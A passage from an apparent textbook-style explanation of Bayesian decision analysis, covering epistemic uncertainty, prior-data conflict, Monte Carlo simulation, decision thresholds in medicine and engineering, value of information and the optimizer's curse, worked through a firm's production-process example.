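Some uncertainty about the next run remains however many observations arrive. If the first four runs average 80, the firm would expect a fifth run to give 50, with a standard deviation of 106. This standard deviation comes from adding the variances of two sources of uncertainty: uncertainty about θ, with a standard deviation of 35.4, and the random error of a single run, with a standard deviation of 100. After a thousand more runs, the firm would know θ almost exactly, but its prediction of the next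 run would still have a standard deviation of about 100.

Engineers call uncertainty about a parameter epistemic and inherent variability aleatory. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. An engineer can measure a beam's strength, for example, but cannot find out the heaviest load it will carry next year.

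Treating an estimated parameter as exact leaves out epistemic uncertainty. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, warn that this common industrial practice is least safe when data are few. In one of their examples, a light bulb maker discards a production line's output if the chance of a bulb lasting two years is below 1 per cent, sells it cheaply if the chance is between 1 and 15 per cent, and releases it normally above that.

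Suppose bulbs fail at a constant rate, and the posterior for this rate is a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve over positive numbers) with a mean of one failure a year and a standard deviation of 0.58. If the rate is fixed at its mean, the chance that a bulb lasts two years is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent. Averaged over the posterior, the chance is 21.6 per cent, because a rate below the mean raises it by more than a rate equally far above the mean lowers it. The maker would sell the bulbs cheaply if it used the first figure and release them normally if it used the second. If ten times as much data cut the standard deviation to 0.18 and left the mean at one, the averaged chance would be 14.4 per cent, but the lifetimes of individual bulbs would vary as much as before.

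The best estimate to report depends on the loss that errors cause. Keller and colleagues show that the posterior average is best when the loss grows with the square of the error. If underestimating a failure probability is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best estimate is the 95th percentile of the posterior distribution.

According to *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026), theorists understand the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty well, but engineering calculations still often mix them.

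Whether data reduce an uncertainty also depends on which data are collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example of an unknown with two possible values. No number of observations made under the usual conditions can distinguish between them, but a single observation made under a different condition reveals the value. The firm would be in a similar position if all its test runs used one supplier's raw material and the gain depended on how the process handled another's. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the standard labels, aleatoric and epistemic, obscure such cases, and that researchers should separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty by modelling how the data are generated.

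### Counting the same data twice

Suppose the firm's manager hears about the test runs before stating a prior, and the analyst then updates that prior with the same runs. The runs count twice. The analyst adds the runs' precision of 0.0004 to a prior that already includes it and gets a total of 0.0012. The posterior standard deviation is then 28.9 instead of 35.4. If the runs average 80, the posterior mean is 60 instead of 50.

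Both errors make the posterior too narrow and put its mean too close to the data. The same thing happens if an analysis counts a published trial twice, once through a pooled estimate in the prior and again as a separate study.

*On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) proves that using the same data a second time adds no information, so the posterior distribution should not change. If the manager's figures already fully reflect the runs, they are posterior figures, and the analyst should use them without another update.

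### Treating correlated readings as independent

Runs made in the same week, with the same operators and the same batch of material, may share part of their error. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average of $n$ runs is

$$\frac{100^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With four runs and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 79, not 50. The runs should then get a weight of 2/7 and the prior 5/7.

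| How the runs enter the analysis, if they average 80 | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, counted once | 50 | 35.4 |
| Independent errors, counted twice by mistake | 60 | 28.9 |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 37 | 42.3 |

If the errors do have that correlation, an analyst who assumes independence will report the first row when the third is correct. As with double counting, the posterior is too narrow and too close to the data. (Errors with a negative correlation partly cancel out, and the mistake then goes the other way.)

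If the firm repeats the runs under the same conditions, the shared part of the error never averages out, so the standard error of the average stays above 70.7 and the posterior standard deviation above 40.8, however many runs it makes. Four runs with different operators and materials could be more informative than forty with the same ones.

If the beacons survive or fail independently, the ships' failure to hear them multiplies the weight of a point within range by 0.08. If they survive or fail together, the multiplier is 0.28, so the silence is much weaker evidence that the wreck is elsewhere.

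### When the prior and the data conflict

If the four runs averaged −200, the firm's posterior mean would be −90. This is outside both the 95 per cent interval for the gain from the prior, −78 to 118, and the one from the runs alone, −298 to −102. The posterior standard deviation would still be 35.4, the same as if the runs had averaged 20, the prior mean.

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) attributes this kind of compromise to the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make values far from the mean extremely improbable. Beta priors have a similar weakness. In *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, Walter and Coolen (2016) explain that updating a conjugate prior hides the conflict by averaging, and that the small posterior variance gives a "false sense of certainty".

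The firm therefore needs a separate check that compares the result with the prior prediction. Before the runs, their average had an expected value of 20 and a standard deviation of 70.7, which combines the uncertainty about θ with the standard error of the average. A result of −200 is 3.1 standard deviations below the expected value, and the probability of a result at least that far away in either direction is about 0.002. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) describes the general form of this check, which locates the observed statistic within its prior predictive distribution.

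*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) instead measures how far the distribution moved from prior to posterior, and compares that with how far the prior implied it would move. In the process example, both checks give the same probability, because the distribution moves further as $x$ gets further from 20.

A check against the posterior distribution is weaker because the data being checked have already shifted that distribution towards themselves. If the firm used its posterior to predict the average of four more runs, it would expect −90 with a standard deviation of 61. An average of −200 is only 1.8 standard deviations from that mean, and a result at least that far away in either direction has a probability of 0.07. *Rejoinder* (2008) criticises posterior predictive checks for using the data twice in this way.

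A conflict does not show whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong, and a rare result can cause one even when both are sound. The firm should first look for mistakes in the test runs, such as a wrong unit or a machine that nobody had adjusted. If it then trusts the runs, it can consider changing the prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) acknowledges that changing a prior after seeing the data may seem improper, but treats it as no different in principle from revising a likelihood that fits badly. In both cases the analyst adds knowledge that the first model, built in limited time, left out.

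The firm could replace its normal prior with one that has heavier tails, such as a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This prior has the same middle half, from −14 to 54, but gives more probability to extreme values. With a result of −200, the posterior then peaks at about −150, much closer to the runs' result. This is an improvement only if the runs are trustworthy. If the operators were still learning the process, the heavier tails would pull the firm's estimate further toward a misleading result.

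Walter and Coolen prefer to use a set of priors, so that a conflict shows up as a wider range of answers. Suppose that experts put the mean of a failure rate between 0.05 and 0.15, and value their own knowledge at somewhere between 5 and 20 tests. Ten new tests follow:

| Failures in ten tests | Posterior mean, prior worth 20 tests | Posterior mean, prior worth 5 to 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
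| 6 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.45 |

The range is equally wide in both rows if the strength of the prior is fixed. If the strength may vary, the range is more than three times as wide after six failures as after one, because the answer depends on how much weight to give the prior.

### Simulation instead of formulas

The normal and beta formulas work because each prior matches its likelihood, which is rarely the case in larger models. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, estimate the prevalence of HIV among men who have sex with men in London by combining surveys, registers and expert beliefs. Much of this evidence relates to prevalence only indirectly, through a network of assumptions, and no formula gives the posterior distribution.

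The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that produce a long series of random parameter values distributed according to the posterior. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Start from any parameter value.
2. Propose a nearby value at random.
3. Compute the prior times the likelihood at both values, and divide the new product by the old one.
4. If the ratio is above 1, move to the new value. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
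5. Record the current value and repeat from step 2.

In the process example with an average of 80, suppose the chain is at 50 and the proposal is 90. The prior at 90 is 0.45 times its value at 50, and the likelihood is 1.17 times its value at 50, so the chain moves with a probability of 0.53. The overall probability of the data, $p(z)$, is the same at both points and cancels out. This is the method's main advantage, because $p(z)$ is usually the hardest part of Bayes' theorem to compute.

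After enough steps, the recorded values can approximate the posterior distribution. Their average estimates the posterior mean. To estimate the expected payoff of an action, analysts calculate its payoff at each value and average the results. Jackson and colleagues used 150,000 such values in the HIV model. Analysts no longer need to write the algorithm themselves. Smith's *Bayesian Inference using Python* teaches risk analysts to do these calculations with PyMC, a free software package.

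Successive values in a chain resemble each other, so 10,000 steps give less information than 10,000 independent draws. The early values also depend on the starting point, so analysts usually discard them. A chain can get stuck near one peak of the posterior and miss another, so analysts run several chains from different starting points and compare the results. Simulation doesn't correct any of the errors described above. If the same data are counted twice, for example, the simulated posterior will still be overconfident.

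## Checking whether the best action has changed

Once the firm has a posterior distribution, it can check whether its old choice still has the highest expected payoff. It can also work out, before the first test run, which results would change the choice. Adopting the new process is best as long as the mean of θ is above 0. After four runs with an average of x, the posterior mean is (20 + x)/2, which is negative only if x is below −20. The critical observation is therefore an average of −20. The firm adopts the process if the average is higher, as it would have done without the runs, and refuses it if the average is lower.

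Before the runs, x has an expected value of 20 and a standard deviation of 70.7, so the probability that it falls below −20 is 0.29. Four possible results show what happens on either side of the critical observation:

| Average of the runs | Posterior mean of θ | Probability that θ is negative | Best action | Gain from changing the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 0.24 | Adopt | none |
| −10 | 5 | 0.44 | Adopt | none |
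| −25 | −2.5 | 0.53 | Refuse | 2.5 |
| −60 | −20 | 0.71 | Refuse | 20 |

Refusing pays 0, so the gain from changing the action is the expected loss that the firm avoids. (Preposterior analysis averages these gains over all the possible results.)

At x = −10, the runs alone suggest a loss, but the firm should still adopt the process because its prior mean of 20 outweighs them. If the firm looked only at the runs, it would refuse whenever x was negative, which happens with probability 0.39. About one time in ten, it would refuse a process that it should adopt.

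The third column measures how settled the choice is. In *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2021) calculate the posterior probability that each action is the best one and collect the data expected to make this distribution more certain. At x = −25, the runs have made the firm surer of θ but less sure of what to do. It should refuse, but the probability that refusing is right is only 0.53, and perfect information would be worth 12.9, compared with 11.5 before the runs.

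For two actions with straight-line payoffs, a normal prior and normal errors, the critical observation is

$$x_c = \theta_b - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\,(m-\theta_b),$$

where $\theta_b$ is the break-even point, $m$ and $\sigma$ are the prior mean and standard deviation, and $s$ is the standard error of the observation. The noisier the observation, the further beyond the break-even point it has to be:

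| Number of runs | Critical average | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −20 | 0.29 |
| 12 | −6.7 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.34 |

The last probability is simply the prior probability that θ is negative.

For models with many parameters, Goda and Yamada (2021), in *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty*, define each parameter's critical value as the value at which the best action changes, after averaging over all the other parameters. Their decision switching probability is the probability that learning a parameter exactly would change the action. In their example, two parameters have standard normal distributions, and the action changes if the first exceeds 1 or the second exceeds 3. The switching probabilities are 0.16 and 0.0013, even if learning either parameter is worth about the same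 on average. In that case, learning the second parameter rarely changes the action, but the gain is much larger when it does.

### Evidence about a yes-or-no state

Some parameters have only two values. For example, a patient either has a disease or does not. Suppose the probability of disease is 0.10 and treatment is worthwhile above 0.25. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

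$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds}\times\frac{p(z\mid\text{disease})}{p(z\mid\text{no disease})}.$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The prior odds are 1/9 and the break-even odds are 1/3, so only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 3 changes the action.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's manufacturer needs much weaker evidence to change its action. The prior probability that the component is fine is 0.70, and leaving it alone breaks even at 0.72. A likelihood ratio of about 1.1 is therefore enough, and the favourable test result has a ratio of 3.5.

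Doctors call the break-even probability the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* sets out their formulas. If $p$ is the probability of disease, treating has an expected utility of $pU_1+(1-p)U_2$ and not treating has $pU_3+(1-p)U_4$. The two are equal when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{U_4-U_2}{U_1-U_3}.$$

The odds of disease at the treatment threshold equal the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. A threshold probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1/3, which means the benefit is three times the harm.

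According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same idea to decisions other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. The threshold can also change during an illness because it depends on how ill the patient is, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, which also notes that researchers do not agree on how to measure the threshold.

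Suppose a test detects the disease in 80 per cent of patients who have it and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of those who do not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and raises the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.47. This is above the treatment threshold of 0.25, so the doctor should treat. A doctor who is unsure of the threshold should still treat if it is below 0.47.

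A weaker test might detect 60 per cent of cases and give false alarms in 25 per cent of healthy patients. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4 and raises the probability of disease to 0.21, so the doctor would not treat the patient whatever the result. Two positive results with independent errors have a combined ratio of 5.8, which is enough to make treatment the better choice.

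The same calculation shows which patients a test can matter for. With the stronger test, a positive result raises the probability above 0.25 only if it started above 0.04. A negative result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, lowers it below 0.25 only if it started below 0.60. For a patient outside the range from 0.04 to 0.60, no result changes the action. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* calls the lower limit the test threshold and the upper limit the test-treatment threshold. If the test is costly or harmful, it is worth doing only in a narrower range.

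### Regions of belief

With more actions or more parameter values, the break-even point becomes a set of boundaries between regions of beliefs, where a belief is any probability distribution over the parameter values. Each action is best in one region, which may be empty, and an observation changes the best action only if the posterior lies outside the region that contains the prior.

De Lara and Gossner (2022), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give an example with two states and four actions:

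| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Best when the probability of state 2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | below 1/3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | between 1/3 and 4/5 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | above 4/5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | never |

With two states, an action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability of state 2. Holmstrom (2003), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, draws the best attainable payoff as the upper envelope of these lines, which is the highest line at each probability. Because the lines are straight, an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief between them, so the beliefs at which it is best form a single interval.

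Holmstrom also gives an example of a signal about two states that are equally likely beforehand. One result, with a probability of 0.6, lowers the probability of state 2 to 1/3, and the other raises it to 3/4. In De Lara and Gossner's problem, B is best at the prior, still best at 3/4, and tied with A at 1/3. The signal is therefore worthless to this decision maker, although it changes the probabilities considerably.

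De Lara and Gossner use the term "confidence set" for the beliefs at which every action that was best under the prior is still best. They prove that information has positive value if and only if the posterior has a positive probability of falling outside this set. In their example, the set runs from 1/3 to 4/5 when the prior is 1/2.

The same new action cannot be strictly better than the old one after every possible result of an observation. The posterior probabilities, averaged over the possible results, equal the prior probabilities, so the new action would already have had the higher expected payoff under the prior. If a firm's analysis implies that it will refuse the process whatever the results of the runs, either the analysis contains a mistake or the firm should refuse now.

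### Clear favourites, ties and gradual choices

The value of a small amount of information depends on where the prior lies. De Lara and Gossner distinguish three cases. In the "confident" case, one action is best at all beliefs close to the prior, so a small change in belief is worth nothing. In the "undecided" case, two or more actions tie for best, and the value is proportional to the size of the change. In the "flexible" case, the best action varies smoothly with the belief, and the value is proportional to the square of the change.

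An insurance problem illustrates three ways that news can affect the best action. An owner can insure a good against total loss by paying a fixed fee plus a price for each unit of cover. If the probability of loss is low, the owner buys nothing, and slightly bad news doesn't change that. At a certain probability, the owner is indifferent between buying nothing and buying a substantial amount, so any news about the risk makes one of the two better. Above that probability, each piece of news changes the best amount of cover a little. The old amount was nearly right, so adjusting it brings only a small gain.

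The production process has a clear favourite, but with a prior mean of 0 it would have a tie. For the smooth case, suppose the firm must also put a forecast of θ in its budget, and that an error of e costs it e²/100. The best forecast is the mean of θ. Now suppose that some news will move the mean up or down by the same amount, with equal probability:

| Decision | Value if the mean moves by 1 | Value if the mean moves by 10 |
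|---|---|---|
| Adopt or refuse, prior mean 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt or refuse, prior mean 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Forecast θ for the budget | 0.01 | 1 |

With a prior mean of 20, the news is worth something only if the mean moves by more than 20.

De Lara and Gossner also consider a decision maker who watches briefly for a rare event that is more frequent in one state than in the other. Usually the event does not occur and the belief barely moves. If it does occur, the belief jumps, and the size of the jump does not shrink as the watching time gets shorter. Even someone with a clear favourite action can therefore gain from watching briefly, provided that one event is enough to move the belief out of the region where that action is best.

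### Adding and removing actions

Adding an action changes the regions, so it can also change which observations matter. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, describes a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only do nothing or put on a cast. If surgery becomes available, it is best only when a displaced break is very likely, so it replaces the cast in part of the cast's region and leaves the boundary between the cast and doing nothing unchanged. If stretching exercises become available instead, they are best at intermediate beliefs and replace each of the original actions in part of its region. A doctor who was undecided between a cast and doing nothing now clearly prefers the exercises, so small pieces of evidence no longer change the decision.

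Whitmeyer proves that adding one action leaves every observation at least as valuable as before, for every prior, if and only if the new action is best only at beliefs where a single existing action was best before. He calls such an action "refining".

Action B in De Lara and Gossner's example is not refining. Without it, A is best when the probability of state 2 is below 0.55, and C is best above that. Holmstrom's signal would then matter, because a rise in that probability from 1/2 to 3/4 changes the best action from A to C. Having the signal would raise the expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.95. With B available, the decision maker gets 2 without any signal, so the signal has no value.

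Removing an action that is best for some beliefs makes some observation less valuable for some prior, provided another such action remains. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor, for example because the firm will apply the decision in three identical factories, doesn't change which beliefs make each action best, but it multiplies each gain by that factor.

### When no observation changes the action

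A decision maker can skip the updating altogether if one of these conditions holds:

- One action is at least as good as the others at every parameter value. If the equipment supplier guaranteed to cover any loss, the firm would adopt whatever the runs showed.
- The prior gives no probability to the values at which another action would be better. An update leaves a probability of zero at zero, so a manager who is certain that θ is positive cannot learn otherwise from any number of runs.
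- The observation has the same likelihood at every parameter value, or tells the firm only about things that affect all the actions equally, such as the rent it pays under either process.
- The strongest possible result is too weak, like a positive result from the weaker medical test above.
- The alternative is no longer open. If the firm has already scrapped the old equipment, it can't refuse the new process.

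In practice, it may be hard to tell a certain manager from an overconfident one. With normal errors, some value of x always reverses the choice, but that value can be extremely unlikely. If the firm's prior had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 50, the critical average of four runs would be −2,000, about 40 standard deviations below the expected result. Before acting on a result like that, the firm should check the runs and the prior, as it would after the average of −200 in the previous section.

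### How much the prior would have to change

A reversal rests on the prior and the likelihood as well as on the data, so the firm should find out how far each would have to change to restore the old choice. At x = −60, the posterior mean with a prior mean of $m$ is $(m-60)/2$. The firm would therefore go back to adopting only if its prior mean were above 60, three times the figure its manager gave. At x = −25, a prior mean just above 25 would be enough. The firm can do the same for its other assumptions, changing one at a time:

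| What would restore adopting | x = −25 | x = −60 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | above 25 | above 60 |
| Prior standard deviation | below 44.7 | below 28.9 |
| Correlation between the errors of the runs | above 0.08 | above 0.67 |

A slight correlation between runs made in the same week would undo the reversal at −25. The reversal at −60 holds with a correlation of 0.5, but not with the prior of the overconfident experts in the earlier section, who gave a standard deviation of 25. That prior gives a posterior mean of 4, so the firm adopts.

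Testing one assumption at a time can make a reversal look more robust than it is. At x = −60, changing the prior mean to 40 does not make adopting the best action again, and neither does changing the prior standard deviation to 35, but making both changes does.

A reanalysis of a clinical trial shows how much the prior can matter. The OPTIMISE trial tested a way of managing patients' blood flow around major gastrointestinal surgery. Its planners hoped to detect a fall in complications and deaths from 50 to 37.5 per cent, but the trial found no significant difference. *Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery* reanalyses the results with several priors. Flat priors, which favour no particular rate, gave much the same answer as the original analysis. A prior based on earlier studies, which had favoured the treatment, suggested that patients benefit. To choose whether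 to use the treatment, a hospital would need the payoffs, including costs and harms, as well as these probabilities of benefit. It would also have to decide whether the earlier studies deserve the weight that the prior gives them.

### Reversals caused by simulation error

An analyst who estimates expected payoffs by simulation can find a reversal that isn't there. In the process example, the posterior standard deviation is 35.4, so the average of $N$ independent draws of θ has a standard error of $35.4/\sqrt{N}$. If the posterior mean is close to the break-even point, the average can easily fall on the wrong side of it:

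| Average of the runs | True posterior mean | Wrong choice with 100 draws | With 1,000 draws | With 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 8% | almost never | almost never |
| −18 | 1 | 39% | 19% | 0.2% |
| −25 | −2.5 | 24% | 1.3% | almost never |

The analyst wrongly concludes that the best action has changed in the first two rows and misses a real change in the last. Such mistakes are most common when they cost the least. At x = −18, the firm would lose only 1,000 euros on average by mistakenly refusing, but it would still be wrong to report that the runs had changed the decision.

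The remedy is to keep drawing until the difference between the expected payoffs is several times its standard error. With a Markov chain, the analyst should base the standard error on the equivalent number of independent draws. Using the same draws for every action also helps, because errors that affect all the actions equally then cancel out.

The usual method for finding a critical value has an outer loop over values of one parameter and an inner loop that averages over all the others. If the inner averages are noisy, the best action can appear to change at values where it doesn't. Goda and Yamada instead start from a random guess at the critical value, draw the other parameters once, and use the difference between the payoffs of two actions to adjust the guess. They then repeat the draw and the adjustment. Each difference is noisy but unbiased, so the guess converges to the value at which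 the two actions have equal expected payoffs.

### The optimizer's curse

Even without simulation error, the highest estimated payoff tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if a decision maker takes value estimates at face value and picks the action with the highest one, that action's true value will on average be lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The true value here is the expected payoff that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find.

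In one example, three actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment from choosing the action with the highest estimate. With ten actions, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the truly best action's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the truly best action's true value. The chosen action's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best action's overestimate, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

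The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler published these figures for three actions with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between true values | Probability of choosing the best action | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

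The original article incorrectly gave the disappointment as 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2. The error came from the simulation model, and a consultant pointed it out. More draws would not have revealed it.

The curse is weaker when the estimates are correlated. If the estimates for several ways of developing an oil field all depend on the same guess at the amount of oil, an error in that guess raises or lowers them together and does little to push one above the others.

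A firm that reverses its choice on the raw data alone suffers from the same curse. Suppose it ignores its prior and refuses the process whenever x is negative. In those cases x averages −50, so the firm believes it is avoiding an average loss of 50,000 euros. If its prior is right, θ averages only −15 in those cases, because x can be negative through chance errors as well as through a bad process.

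Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as noisy observations, combine them with a prior, and rank the actions by their posterior means. The curse then disappears, because each posterior mean already allows for the error in its estimate, and choosing the highest uses no information beyond the estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms this in 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the experiments whose estimates passed a significance test, the raw estimates were too high on average but the posterior means were not, whatever significance threshold the researchers used. Their prior was the distribution that had generated the true effects, which real decision makers rarely know.

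The optimizer's curse distorts the estimated payoff more often than it changes the choice. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), makes this point and describes the same bias in decision trees. If an analyst estimates the payoffs on each branch by sampling, takes the higher one and averages over the branches, the tree's value comes out too high. Another blogger, titotal, simulated a choice between charities 10,000 times in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The top estimate was typically about 25 per cent too high, but the charity with that estimate was the best one slightly more than half the time. When it wasn't, the best charity usually had one of the top three estimates.

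Correcting the estimates can change the choice when some are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents printed on it. One box has an exact estimate of 50. The other nine estimates have random errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so someone who trusts the printed numbers picks the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the exact box holds.

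Someone who did not know the contents could use a prior. The errors have a standard deviation of about 8. If the prior for the number of coins in a box is roughly normal with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, the posterior mean for the box marked 60 is about 49, so the box marked 50 is better. If the prior standard deviation is 10 instead, the posterior mean is 54 and the box marked 60 is better.

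Noise has a similar effect on selection by a fixed standard. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that a minimum raw score admits too many candidates from a group whose scores are noisier, and that those it admits are worse. It also gives evidence of the winner's curse, the version of this problem that affects auctions. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, the winning bid averaged $10.01.

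The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that, in randomised experiments, the best method for estimating the value of the chosen option differs from the best method for limiting the loss from a wrong choice.

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy needs probability distributions that the decision maker may not have. He suggests setting a minimum acceptable payoff and choosing the action whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its usual error, before the payoff fell below that minimum. For someone who needs at least 48 coins, the exact box is the safest choice, since its estimate cannot be wrong. But it holds fewer than 55 coins, so the box marked 60 is the best of the ten for someone who needs that many. This method needs no prior, but the choice depends on the minimum, which the decision maker has to justify.

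## When lower uncertainty changes the action but the estimate stays the same

Suppose the four test runs of the new process average exactly 20, the value the firm expected. The posterior mean of θ is still 20, but the standard deviation falls from 50 to 35.4. The probability of a loss falls from 0.34 to 0.29, and the expected opportunity loss of adopting falls from 11.5 to 6.3. Adopting is still the best choice here, but in other problems, narrowing the distribution without moving the estimate can change the best action.

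### When only the mean matters

When every payoff is linear in θ, the best action depends only on the mean of θ, as it did under the prior. This assumes a risk-neutral decision maker, who values an uncertain gain at its average.

Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a chemical manufacturer choosing among three processes for one year, after ten pilot experiments on each. The product sells for $1 a pound, and process A also needs a $7,500 mixer:

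| Process | Batches | Cost per batch | Average yield per batch | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | $500 | 950 lb | $42,000 |
| B | 100 | $600 | 1,000 lb | $40,000 |
| C | 90 | $700 | 1,150 lb | $40,500 |

The manufacturer should choose A, even though it has the lowest yield and the differences between the three profits are not statistically significant. If the true profits were equal, two-thirds of such sets of experiments would show differences at least this large. If ten more experiments on each process gave the same averages, the manufacturer would know the yields more precisely but would still choose A.

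The payoffs themselves can be curved, as long as the difference between any two of them is a straight line in θ. In the earlier budget example, a forecast that misses θ by $e$ costs the firm $e^2/100$. The costs of forecasting $a$ and $b$ differ by

$$\frac{(a-\theta)^2-(b-\theta)^2}{100}=\frac{(a-b)(a+b-2\theta)}{100},$$

because the $\theta^2$ terms cancel. The best forecast is the mean, whatever the spread. When the runs average 20, the expected cost of that forecast falls from 25 to 12.5, but the forecast stays at 20.

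The same thing happens in a production-planning problem that Raiffa and Schlaifer take from the economists Henri Theil and Herbert Simon. A factory has costs proportional to the square of any gap between output and demand, and to the square of any change in output from one period to the next. It can find the right output for the first period by replacing every future demand with its mean. Raiffa and Schlaifer call a number that can replace a whole distribution like this a certainty equivalent.

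### A beam that may fail

An engineer can strengthen a beam or leave it as it is. The beam's safety margin is its strength minus the load on it, and the beam fails if the margin is below 0. The engineer's prior for the margin is normal, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A failure costs 1,000. Strengthening costs 10 and removes the risk.

The expected cost of leaving the beam is 1,000 times the failure probability, so the break-even probability is 0.01. If the margin has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the failure probability is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, which is below 0.01 when $m/\sigma$ is above 2.33. Under the prior, the ratio is 2 and the failure probability is 0.0228. Leaving the beam has an expected cost of 22.8, so the engineer should strengthen it.

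Now suppose that an inspection measures the margin with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1.5. The prior and the reading get equal weight, and the posterior standard deviation is 1.06 whatever the reading:

| Reading | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Failure probability | Expected cost of leaving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 3 | 1.50 | 0.0228 | 22.8 | Strengthen |
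| 3 | 3 | 1.06 | 0.0023 | 2.3 | Leave |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.0092 | 9.2 | Leave |
| 1 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.0297 | 29.7 | Strengthen |

A reading of exactly 3, the expected value, leaves the estimate unchanged but cuts the failure probability to a tenth of its previous value, so the engineer should leave the beam. Any reading above 1.93 leads to the same decision. A reading of 2, for example, lowers the estimated margin, but the reduction in uncertainty outweighs this. Before the inspection, the probability of a reading above 1.93 is 0.69.

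Inspecting the beam does not make it stronger, so the posterior failure probability, averaged over all possible readings, is still 0.0228. The average is about 0.002 for readings above 1.93 and about 0.07 for the rest, so we can use the reading to decide whether strengthening is worth its price.

Friedli and colleagues test their methods on a similar choice, with separate distributions for load and resistance. The load has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the resistance has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.73, and a failure costs 1,000,000. The prior failure probability is 0.007. If a very accurate measurement gives a resistance of exactly 12, the failure probability falls to about 0.0006. If preventing the failure costs 5,000, prevention is the better action before the measurement, but leaving the system alone is better after any reading above about 10.7.

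Friedli and colleagues also show that small probabilities are hard to estimate by simulation. With 8,000 draws, an estimated failure probability near 0.01 has a standard error of about a tenth of its value. For the beam with a reading of 2, that error puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.01 fairly often. They therefore add a method designed for rare events whenever an estimate falls below 0.05.

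How much an observation narrows the distribution depends on what it tests. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) tracks the computed reliability of a group of structures as evidence comes in. Favourable measurements of the structures' capacity raised it significantly, but a first year without failure raised it only slightly, because the environmental load that year was low and did not test how the structures would withstand a high one.

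### Stocking for uncertain demand

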